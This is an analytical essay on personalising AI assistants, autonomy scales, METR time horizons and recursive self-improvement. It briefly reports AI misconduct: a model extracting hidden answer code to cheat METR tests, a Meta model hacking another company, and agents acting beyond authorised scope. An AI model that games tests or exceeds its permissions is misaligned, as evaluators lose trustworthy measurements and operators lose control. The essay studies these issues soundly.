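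In *Personal LLM Agents*, an early attempt to grade personal assistants, Li, Wen and colleagues (2024) talked to 25 experts from eight companies and proposed a single scale of five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. At level 1 the assistant follows exact steps, such as opening an app. At level 2 it fills in the steps of a fixed task, so the user can just ask for the weather in Beijing. At level 3 it makes a plan. If the user wants Alice to know tomorrow's schedule, the assistant looks through the calendar and chat history, writes a summary and sends it. At level 4 it draws on the user's history and offers help without being asked. At level 5 it is an "Autonomous Avatar", which can attend a meeting for the user and give opinions based on the user's work log.

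The scale suits a product whose skill, knowledge and authority grow together. It works badly for a cautious user who lets the assistant read all her letters but not send any, because that assistant has level 4 knowledge but less authority than the level 3 example. Authority also increases at several points on the scale. In one level 4 example, an agent detects a fall in the bathroom and decides whether to ask the user, tell the family or call for help. That decision requires some knowledge of the user's age and health, but above all it requires permission to raise an alarm.

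### From remembering facts to following a changing person

Most research tests knowledge of the user rather than service or authority. LaMP, one of the earlier benchmarks, tests whether a model can adapt to one person's past writing and choices, for example by writing a headline as a particular journalist would. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) classes this as mimicking a style, which is different from adapting an answer to the person who asked for it, because a model can imitate someone's writing without knowing what would help them.

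LongMemEval tests memory across many conversations, including whether a model's answers reflect changes in the facts. If a user mentions in March that she has moved from Leeds to York, the model shouldn't place her in Leeds in June. The histories range from 115,000 to over 1.5 million tokens (words or parts of words), according to *PERMA* (2026). *PERMA* objects that such tests measure access to past information rather than how well a model gradually works out what someone likes. PersonaMem comes closer to measuring this by giving the model many sessions with a user whose profile develops over time. *Towards Natural Personalization* criticises PersonaMem for neglecting preferences that the user only implies and for not testing replies that the model writes freely.

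Newer benchmarks are meant to fill these gaps. A second version of PersonaMem focuses on implied preferences. *AlpsBench* (2026) uses real conversations between people and language models, while many other benchmarks use invented ones. It tests whether a model can extract, update, retrieve and use personal information. HorizonBench tests whether a model can tell that a preference has changed when the user never mentions the change.

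*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), built at Meta and several other institutions, has 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations with an assistant. In the sample item, the user is Mei Ling Chen, who runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a break-up in September, she asks the assistant to listen and not lecture, and she enjoys its gentle stories about artisans restoring a temple mural. Over the next two months, her restaurant has a fire and she wins a heritage award, among other events, and by November she prefers a step-by-step plan when she needs support. In December she has to debate a rezoning vote on the radio and asks for "a confidence jolt".

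The model chooses among five replies. One tells her an inspiring story, which she would have liked in September. The correct one gives her three steps for the next day, starting with her opening line. The other three offer reflective questions, quick tips and open-ended sympathy, respectively. All five would suit the occasion, so the model can identify the correct one only if it knows what she now prefers.

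Each of the 4,245 questions has one correct reply, and random guessing would get 20 per cent. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 per cent, and ten models did worse than guessing. Models can score below chance because Li, Paranjape and colleagues kept only the questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history. This removes questions where the correct reply looks best even without the history. It also makes the benchmark much harder than ordinary use, so a score of 52.8 per cent doesn't mean that the assistant misjudges its user half the time.

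The paper's main claim is that models remember what a user said but fail to update their picture of the user. The overall results only modestly support this. On average, 29.2 per cent of wrong answers matched the user's outdated preference, compared with the 25 per cent expected if wrong answers were spread evenly. Models were also only 2.7 percentage points worse on preferences that had changed than on ones that hadn't, so most of their mistakes must have another cause.

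In a smaller but more convincing experiment, the researchers took 200 questions and removed everything from the history except the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 58.0 per cent, slightly less than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 points respectively. The models could evidently use the new preference when it was stated, but they often failed to infer it from events. Astra had learned unfamiliar games very efficiently a few months earlier, yet it did less than half as well as Argon at keeping track of a user's preferences.

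The expected inference may be wrong, since a real restaurant owner might win an award and go on liking stories. When three people read what the user had written about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 86.7 per cent of 60 questions, so roughly one in eight is debatable. Evidence from real people supports the general idea that events change preferences. In a 13-week study of 160 participants, 17.5 per cent of planned events, such as new experiences they had arranged, came with large shifts in several related preferences.

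Searching the history for useful passages didn't solve the problem. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the ten passages ranked highest by a standard keyword search, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.2 per cent. The search looks for words like those in the question, but a conversation about an award shares few words with a request for encouragement. Google's product also depends on selecting passages, because a person's emails and photos often far exceed the one million tokens that Gemini 3 can process at once. Venkatachary lists a similar failure among the product's known problems. Gemini may suggest booking an anniversary dinner with a partner from whom the user has separated.

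### Too much memory

A system can also apply a correct fact in the wrong place. Venkatachary calls this "tunnel vision" and gives the example of a coffee lover who asks for an itinerary for Australia and gets one built around coffee shops. In another example from the paper, a man buys heavy metal tickets for his brother's birthday, then gets recommendations for heavy metal concerts.

*OP-Bench* (2026) measures this problem by testing for irrelevant personal details, repetition and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding a memory system to a model lowered its score by between 26.2 and 61.1 per cent, depending on the configuration. The test uses synthetic conversations, so the size of the drop in everyday use is unknown. The same memory systems would raise a model's score on a benchmark like LongMemEval if they helped it recall more facts, so someone choosing an assistant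 would need both kinds of score.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows users several replies that use their stored information in different ways, and trains a model on which ones they prefer. This seems better than a fixed rule about when to personalise a reply, because a tour of Melbourne's cafés may delight one traveller and seem ridiculous to another.

### Scoring well and serving badly

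A system that followed a user's preferences perfectly could still serve that user badly. In an invented example, Daniel is planning a restaurant, and for months he has rewarded his assistant's encouraging replies and complained whenever it lectured him. But early on, he wrote that he wanted to know if the numbers stopped adding up, even if he didn't want to hear it. In June, his spreadsheet shows that his savings will last eight weeks. He is about to sign a five-year lease and asks the assistant for encouragement.

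In a test like HorizonBench, the correct reply would be the warm one, since Daniel currently prefers warmth when he wants support. But his considered wish, what he wants when he thinks calmly about his life and knows the facts, is for the assistant to mention the eight weeks. The test couldn't reveal a failure to mention them, because its designers write the five replies to differ only in the preference being tested. If none of the replies includes a warning, a system can get full marks and still let him sign the lease. This limits what the score means but isn't a mistake in the test, since Li, Paranjape and colleagues claim only to measure fit with the user's current preferences.

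Asking users directly is of limited help. If Daniel rates each reply as he reads it, he will probably prefer the encouragement. A better test would ask him again a month later whether he was glad of the advice. This is practical, since participants in the 13-week study answered seven rounds of questions. But people judge advice by how things turned out, so Daniel might resent a sensible warning if the restaurant succeeded.

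But a system that acts on its own theory of what people would want on reflection can become a nuisance or a censor. Zuckerberg complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school because it considered standardised testing unethical. Daniel's case is easier because he gave the instruction himself. The assistant can mention the eight weeks, offer any honest encouragement it has, and let him decide about the lease.

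### Meta's case, and the objections

Zuckerberg argues that each person should direct their own superintelligence because people want different things. He writes that no single system can satisfy opposing values, so nobody should try to build one benevolent superintelligence for everyone. If each person has their own, he argues, people with competing interests will keep each other in check. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer: if only one person had one, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today.

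The first part of the argument is strong. A neighbour who wants quiet and a neighbour who plays the drums can't both get their way, however wise the system. But the AI lawyers Zuckerberg describes are equal only if both sides can use the same amount of computing power. He promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more. A property company suing a tenant could then buy its lawyer a thousand times as much computing time as the tenant's lawyer has. Giving everyone access might still leave the tenant better off than today, when many tenants have no lawyer, but it wouldn't by itself produce the balance the argument depends on.

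Zuckerberg also redefines alignment, the problem of making an AI do what people want, as helping each person achieve their own goals within "important legal and safety boundaries". Meta would set those boundaries for its own agents. To address the worry about a single company's power, he wants several competing laboratories with different values, open models, and a board of directors at Meta that approves the safety criteria for releases. Those are real checks, but a board can only check its own company, and competition helps only if people can easily change agents.

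The weakest step is his claim that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He reasons that people won't trust an agent that acts against them. But people often use things they wish they used less. Billions of users would show that the agents were attractive, but an attractive agent could still encourage people to sign bad leases, as Daniel's does.

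Critics have focused on Meta's own interests. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* says the future in the essay is "primarily good for Meta", and the blog post *The Future is for Everyone Meta* calls it "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". PPC Land notes that the word "advertising" never appears in the essay, although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for the computers. Advertising is directly relevant to whether an agent serves its user's goals. When Zuckerberg's agent orders flour for his daughter's baking, somebody has to choose the brand, and the essay does not commit to keeping advertisers out of that choice.

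Because superintelligence has no set threshold, Meta could deliver a competent household assistant and call it personal superintelligence, and nobody could prove the company wrong.

Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026) notes that Zuckerberg's vision assumes people will hand over vast amounts of personal information. He responds by promising a private mode in which even Meta can't see the information a user's agent holds, similar to the encryption on WhatsApp. The comparison is imperfect because WhatsApp only has to deliver a message, while an agent has to process its contents. Apple is at least attempting this with Siri AI, which handles some requests on the device and sends others to servers that, according to Apple, neither store the data nor let the company read it. Outside experts can check this claim.

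Google's promises show why such details need careful reading. Woodward writes that Gemini doesn't train directly on a user's inbox but does train on limited information, such as prompts and replies, after Google filters or obscures personal data. Venkatachary also lists the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that Gemini used to answer. If Gemini used a few lines from an email in an answer, those lines could therefore end up in the training material, though in filtered form.

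An agent could keep every secret and still serve someone else's goals, for example by recommending whichever shop paid its maker. Privacy also wouldn't make the agent safe to trust with authority. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) appeared under a headline about a Meta model that had hacked another company days earlier.

A further problem is that users become more dependent on the agent as it improves. An agent that has learned a family's allergies, debts and quarrels over five years is much more useful than a new one, so it would be hard to leave even if a competitor offered a more capable model. Zuckerberg's balance of power relies on people being free to leave, but the essay doesn't promise that they could take their agent's memory with them. A user can also come to depend on the agent's judgement. Someone who lets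 it answer friends' messages for years may find it hard to go back to answering them alone, yet the agent would score well over those years on a benchmark that rewards it for predicting the user's replies.

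## Autonomy: how it is graded and measured

Autonomy here means operating without human involvement. An agent that answers a family's messages for years without checking with anyone is highly autonomous, even if the messages are routine and the family chose all its goals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes this meaning from robotics, where the word broadly refers to running for a long time without a human operator. People also use "autonomy" to mean choosing one's own goals or governing oneself, which makes an unsupervised machine sound stranger than it usually is.

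*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, grades a system's autonomy by what it does without its principal, the person or group it works for. Generating its own goals falls under a separate scale, for goal complexity, and appears only at the top of that scale. Waymo's driverless taxi gets the second-highest grade for autonomy, although the passenger chooses the destination.

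In philosophy, autonomy means self-government. A dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can ask herself why she eats under stress, dislike the answer and adopt a rule about it. Philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt treat this ability to reflect on one's own desires as what sets human agency apart. Self-government differs from independence. A woman who governs herself may still consult friends before changing jobs, while a warehouse robot can work alone all night without governing itself in this sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require an agent to have mental states like a person's, so a high grade for autonomy doesn't imply that a machine reflects on anything.

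Some autonomy scales grade systems by how much help they need, but their top level also depends on whether the system chooses its own goals. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades systems that do science by how much people intervene, and warns that the levels don't measure intelligence or scientific merit. At level 4, a system runs a whole research programme within a field that people have chosen. At level 5, it also identifies the important problems. A system that worked for three years without help in a field chosen by a laboratory would still be at level 4, because reaching level 5 depends on choosing goals.

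### What a system could do, may do and does

Even in the plain sense of operating without people, a system's autonomy can refer to three things: what it could do without a person (capacity for autonomy), what it is allowed to do without one (permitted autonomy), and how much it actually does without one (exercised autonomy).

Suppose a firm has an accounts agent that could handle every invoice correctly by itself. The firm lets it pay invoices under £500 but requires a manager's signature for the rest. Of 300 small invoices, the agent pays 200 and asks about the other 100 because it doesn't recognise the suppliers. It can handle every invoice and is allowed to pay the small ones, but it acts autonomously on only two-thirds of those. If the manager signs the large invoices without reading them, the agent is in practice deciding those too, although the rules haven't changed.

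Exercised autonomy can also exceed capacity, when a system works alone on a task it can only do well with help. If the firm had bought a worse agent and supervised it just as little, that agent would have exercised the same autonomy but made some duplicate payments.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may be very autonomous if it processes sums in the background all day without supervision. An agent with a web browser, a bank login and an email account has much more agency, but it is less autonomous if it asks for approval before each step. The number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor guide to its autonomy.

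### Grading the user, the system or the work

Autonomy scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea work. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) lists another ten levels for robots, from manual control to full automation. Most of the recent scales for AI are based on the shorter 0-to-5 scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The table compares three of them.

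| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user is | Morris and colleagues: the AI is | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | Absent | Only what the principal dictates |
| 1 | An operator | A tool | One automated task |
| 2 | A collaborator | A consultant | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over |
| 3 | A consultant | A collaborator | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions |
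| 4 | An approver | An expert | All tasks in certain circumstances |
| 5 | An observer | An agent | All tasks, without oversight |

Level numbers from different schemes aren't interchangeable. "Consultant" is the user's role at level 3 of one scheme and the AI's role at level 2 of another, so a company that advertises "consultant-level autonomy" could mean an agent that leads the work or one that waits for questions.

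Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and they support this with five designs for the same agent. The model can operate a computer's screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. A user asks for help finding out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. All five designs have the same model, tools, computer and request.

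When the user is an operator, she does the planning, and the agent does only what she has requested or approved. For example, it suggests queries when she opens a search engine, summarizes a report when she clicks for a summary, and offers suggestions for her code when she opens a dataset.

When she is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She gives the agent the reading but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis for herself. When the agent reaches an article behind a paywall, it tells her, and she decides to let it skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, she can take over its part of the work.

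As a consultant, she has less control. The agent plans and carries out most of the project, and asks her which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. She doesn't want any data analysis until she has seen the research questions, so it drops that step from the plan. She can pause it and request changes, but she can't edit its work or take over from it.

As an approver, she sees the plan, but the agent doesn't ask for her opinion of it. The agent picks its own datasets and stops only when it needs a password, a software key or her consent to a consequential action. Before it writes the report, it asks her to confirm that an informal, bulleted document will do. An agent that treated her as a consultant might have asked what she wanted from the report.

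As an observer, she gets a finished report with charts. She can read a log of what the agent did and press an emergency off-switch, but she can't answer questions or correct mistakes while it works. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this design may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They would consider it in a sealed test environment, or for material so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse.

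The example shows that a model's ability doesn't determine an agent's autonomy, since all five agents would get the same score on a benchmark of the model. Ability still limits the choice of level, because a weak model in the observer design would produce a bad report. A single level also doesn't suit many products. The user in the example might want to be an observer while the agent reads and an operator if it ever sends an email in her name.

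A higher level of autonomy doesn't always mean more danger. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that can do so only after its user clicks "approve". A safety test for whether an agent can earn money by itself would flag only the first, though the risks are similar if the user is willing to click.

#### The system's role

Morris and colleagues published their autonomy levels in 2023, alongside the grid of performance and generality described earlier. On their scale, a search engine is a tool, a model that summarises documents on request is a consultant, and a chess program that trains a player is a collaborator. At the expert level, the AI drives the work and a person gives guidance or does some subtasks. They say that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels but doesn't determine which one people use. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, a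 learner may still need a car with no automation, and so may an examiner testing whether the learner can drive.

Unusually, the scale's top level implies that the AI can act in line with people's wishes without constant oversight and consult them when needed. An agent that ran unsupervised for a month and emptied its owner's bank account against the owner's wishes wouldn't qualify, even though it acted almost entirely independently. This condition is sensible for deciding what to deploy, but it makes the scale unsuitable for describing accidents.

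Morris and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that a system can combine high automation with high human control. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people cede control as systems become more autonomous. Each side is right about a different kind of control. The owner of a washing machine takes no part in the wash, but she controls the result because she picks the programme and knows what it will do. She would lose that control if the machine chose its own programme from a vague instruction to get things clean. Agents are useful largely because they accept vague instructions, so Mitchell and colleagues' view seems to fit them better.

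#### The work done without a person

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* grades autonomy by how much of its own work a system can do alone. ChatGPT-3.5 is at level 2 because a person has to start each task and check the answer. The Go program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a web browser are both at level 3, although one plays a board game and the other can do office work. This is fair because the scale does not measure the range of tasks a system can do. AlphaGo chose its moves without help, but people had to start the games, fix technical problems and follow the tournament's rules.

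However, the descriptions mix ability with permission. At level 2, the principal must be ready to take control at any time, which may be because the system would otherwise fail or because somebody has made a rule. Engineers would have to improve the system in the first case, while a manager could change the rule in the second.

### Grading capability and permission separately

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) address this problem with two scales in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They work at ExxonMobil and wrote the scheme for the company's own reviews of AI projects. They compare an agent to a person in an organisation who can do a task alone but must seek approval first.

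| Level | Capability: the system can | Permission: people are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return results when someone calls it | "Hands on": they carry out the task, calling the agent as they need it |
| 2 | Help people decide | "Instructions on": the agent advises and people act |
| 3 | Complete tasks that people define | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | "Mind on": people set goals and limits beforehand |
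| 5 | Run entire operations | "Mind off": people only set policies |

A reviewer first grades the system's capability, which sets a ceiling on the permission. The reviewer then considers how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable, and lowers the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at level 1, the team has to redesign the system. Reversibility matters most at level 3. A coding agent that saves its changes in a version-control system can qualify for that level, because a programmer can restore the old version, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant can't.

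The paper applies the scheme to two systems already in use. One finds gaps in drilling data, works out what caused them and repairs them. Its capability is level 4, but the company permits only level 3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depend on it. The other system helps engineers at oil and gas fields, who have about 20,000 written reports to review each year. Its capability is level 3, but it is permitted only level 2, which limits it to giving advice, because a crew cannot undo installing the wrong equipment down a well.

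The first system's grade also depends on whether the reviewer assesses the whole system or each agent separately. It consists of several specialised agents under a supervising one, and each specialist reaches only level 3. Together they can turn "find and fix data gaps" into a plan and carry it out, which is level 4, so grading the agents separately would have underestimated the system's autonomy.

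Separate scores for capability and permission are an improvement on a single score. The company could cut the data system's permission from 3 to 2 after a bad week without lowering its capability score. But limiting permission by capability doesn't suit simple machines. A thermostat belongs at level 1 for capability, where the highest permission is to act when a person calls it, yet people let it heat their houses unattended for months. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within tight limits, but their table doesn't allow for this.

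Neither score measures the autonomy a system exercises in practice. If the supervisor of the data system approves every repair without checking it, the system still officially has level 3 permission but works much as it would at level 4.

#### Testing how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose a test that would come closer to observed behaviour. An agent first attempts a set of tasks without help from a user on standby. If it falls short of a pass mark, the user may approve or reject its actions in the next round, then give advice in the one after, and so on. Suppose the pass mark is 80 per cent and the agent scores 55 alone, 70 with approvals and 85 with advice. It needed the user as a consultant, so it is at level 3. Most tests of agents measure only how many tasks they finish, so they would record only the unaided score of 55.

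The weakness is that an agent may need a person for two different reasons. One agent can't work out which supplier to pay, while another can, but its developer has programmed it to wait for a signature. Both fail when nobody answers and succeed when somebody does, so they may get the same level. To find the second agent's capacity, the tester would have to remove its restriction and run it again.

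### Time horizons: a measure of capacity

The best-known measure of capacity is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

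METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It then runs each AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve that relates success to task length. One way of writing the curve is:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic with time on a logarithmic scale, so the chance depends on the ratio of $t$ to $h$. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half whatever the value of $\beta$.

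The table shows two invented agents that both have a horizon of two hours.

| Length of task for a person | Agent A ($\beta = 1$) | Agent B ($\beta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which would be 30 minutes for A and an hour for B. An employer who can't tolerate many failures should therefore prefer B, but the 50 per cent horizon wouldn't show this. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces the measure as the longest task a model can complete. That is incorrect, because A completes a fifth of the eight-hour tasks and fails a fifth of the half-hour ones.

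Real agents' performance is less smooth than the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When an agent fails a task because it lacks a skill, trying again may not help.

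The hours in METR's time horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person. Many people misread them as the length of time an AI can work by itself, but agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complex program, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

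#### The values, and how far to trust them

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. The new estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. GPT-5's new estimate is 56 per cent longer than its earlier one of 137 minutes, although METR says that the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation error that had inflated recent models' horizons by as much as a quarter.

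Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later readings are closer to four months. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test. Few very long tasks were left to separate it from a better model, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a person would need. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

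METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs that involved cheating.

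The way testers score cheating can greatly change an agent's measured time horizon. Suppose an agent attempts an eight-hour task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheated runs count as failures, 50 per cent if they are discarded, and 70 per cent if they count as successes. Eight hours is therefore beyond the agent's horizon under the first method, exactly at it under the second, and well within it under the third.

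None of the three values is simply correct. Counting cheating as failure best suits an employer who wants the job done within the rules, but it may understate ability, because the agent might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do. METR adds that the wording of its instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so some of the difference may have come from the test.

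METR published its newest update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on programming tasks is weak evidence of how well models do this kind of work, where nobody can check the result quickly.

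#### Why a horizon is silent about permission

METR gives its agents a contained workspace, the tools they need and nobody to ask. This is the right way to measure what they could do unaided, but it leaves out what they are allowed to do. ExxonMobil's advisory system, for example, would have the same time horizon if the company let it order equipment.

A system's time horizon doesn't establish what it can do in a particular workplace. METR's tasks have clearer instructions than most jobs and don't depend on other people. METR also expects experienced employees to be faster than the people it hires to time the tasks, who start without any background. A repair that takes a newcomer eight hours might take the programmer who wrote the code two, so a system that can do it would have an eight-hour horizon in the test but a two-hour horizon in the office.

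### Measuring the autonomy that agents exercise

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how their own staff use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed on their own 46 per cent of research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. In more than half the cases, researchers therefore still had to step in or do without a result.

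METR's curve allows a rough comparison of these rates with the test results. If tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the two ranges, the October rates imply a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours. METR measured 12 or 16 hours for models released earlier in the year. The models and tasks differ, and OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a gap was to be expected, but this one is large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the same kinds of data and concludes that benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He is right that the test hours shouldn't be read as hours of office work, although METR says much the same about its own measure.

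The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35 per cent of those that involved launching it, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. At these rates, a team that gives its agents 50 monitoring tasks and 50 of these coding tasks will see 52 per cent completed. If it switches to 80 and 20, the figure will rise to 68 per cent even if the agents have not improved. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff may have changed what they delegate as models improved, according to the Russian technology site ixbt's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

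The article also reports that agents' working time grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. These figures measure how much work agents do rather than how autonomously they do it. Sixteen agents that each ask a question every ten minutes log many hours but need near-constant supervision. A better measure of autonomy would be how long each agent works between questions and how much depends on what it does during that time.

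TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. The researchers behind GPT-6 Astra said people still supplied most of its main ideas, though one who works on the early stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put that share at 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervise the work Claude leads, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the research happens without people. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. A model that rates generously could inflate the level, and a change of rating model could distort the trend, though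 this isn't a reason to dismiss such a large rise.

METR's staff could look more closely because they worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that people at the company told them research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This fits the 26 per cent figure if "leading" resembles the work of a senior employee whose manager still reads the results, but not if it means that Claude does a quarter of the research alone. Outsiders can't check much further because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

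All these figures concern work that someone had asked an agent to do. In 2026, agents at several AI companies also acted outside the scope their operators had authorised, so exercised autonomy can exceed permitted autonomy even when the permission is clear. Sol's cheating in METR's tests was a smaller example, since it used a method that the task forbade but did not block. An instruction not to open a file limits an agent only if the agent complies, whereas a password it doesn't have limits it until it finds a way around. An operator who wants to know how much autonomy an agent exercises therefore has to check what it did rather than rely on the settings page.

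## Whether the four properties can occur apart

Two properties of AI systems can be logically independent but correlated in practice. They are logically independent if a system could have either one without the other, and correlated if systems that have one usually have the other too. A restaurant's price and quality are related in this way. A restaurant can be expensive and bad, or cheap and good, but price and quality tend to go together because good cooks and fresh fish cost money.

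The four properties are largely independent in the logical sense, as a calculator and a thermostat show. The main exception is that a superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, has to be broad. But these simple machines are weak evidence about whether a company that builds one of the properties into a very capable system will also produce the others.

### From AGI to superintelligence

An AGI at about the human level wouldn't be a superintelligence, but it might soon lead to one. Software is easy to copy, so a company with one AI system that can do research as well as a person could run as many copies as its chips allow. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, then to hundreds of thousands. Keep The Future Human's *What are AGI and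 superintelligence?*, a chapter of an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, adds that more computing power can make a machine think faster, and that engineers can merge what separate networks have learned. People take much longer to pass on what they learn. If the copies design a better model, copies of that model can design the next one, and so on.

However, copies of a model share its weaknesses, so if it can't tell which experiments are worth running, 100,000 copies will run many poor ones. The human level may also be further from superintelligence than it seems. *Four Phases of AGI* points out that governments and large corporations employ up to tens of millions of people, so a machine that outdoes one person may still be several orders of magnitude short of outdoing a society. The essay reproduces a 1999 chart in which Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would match one human brain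 in 2023 and all human brains in 2050. Computing power is a crude measure of what a society can do, but his prediction put 27 years between the two levels, while many people expect AI to cross that gap almost at once.

#### How strong the loop has to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI research by AI would keep speeding up. Its test is "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress gets faster even if a company adds no people or chips. This is less extreme than an intelligence explosion, which the paper defines as capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. In the paper's models it may not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas can grow faster than the machines improve.

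In simplified notation, their condition is:

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort that a company gets when its AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The return to research, $r$, is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that 1 per cent more research effort eventually produces. Algorithms are twice as efficient if they need half the computing power to train an equally good model. Finally, $c$ converts efficiency back into points on the index.

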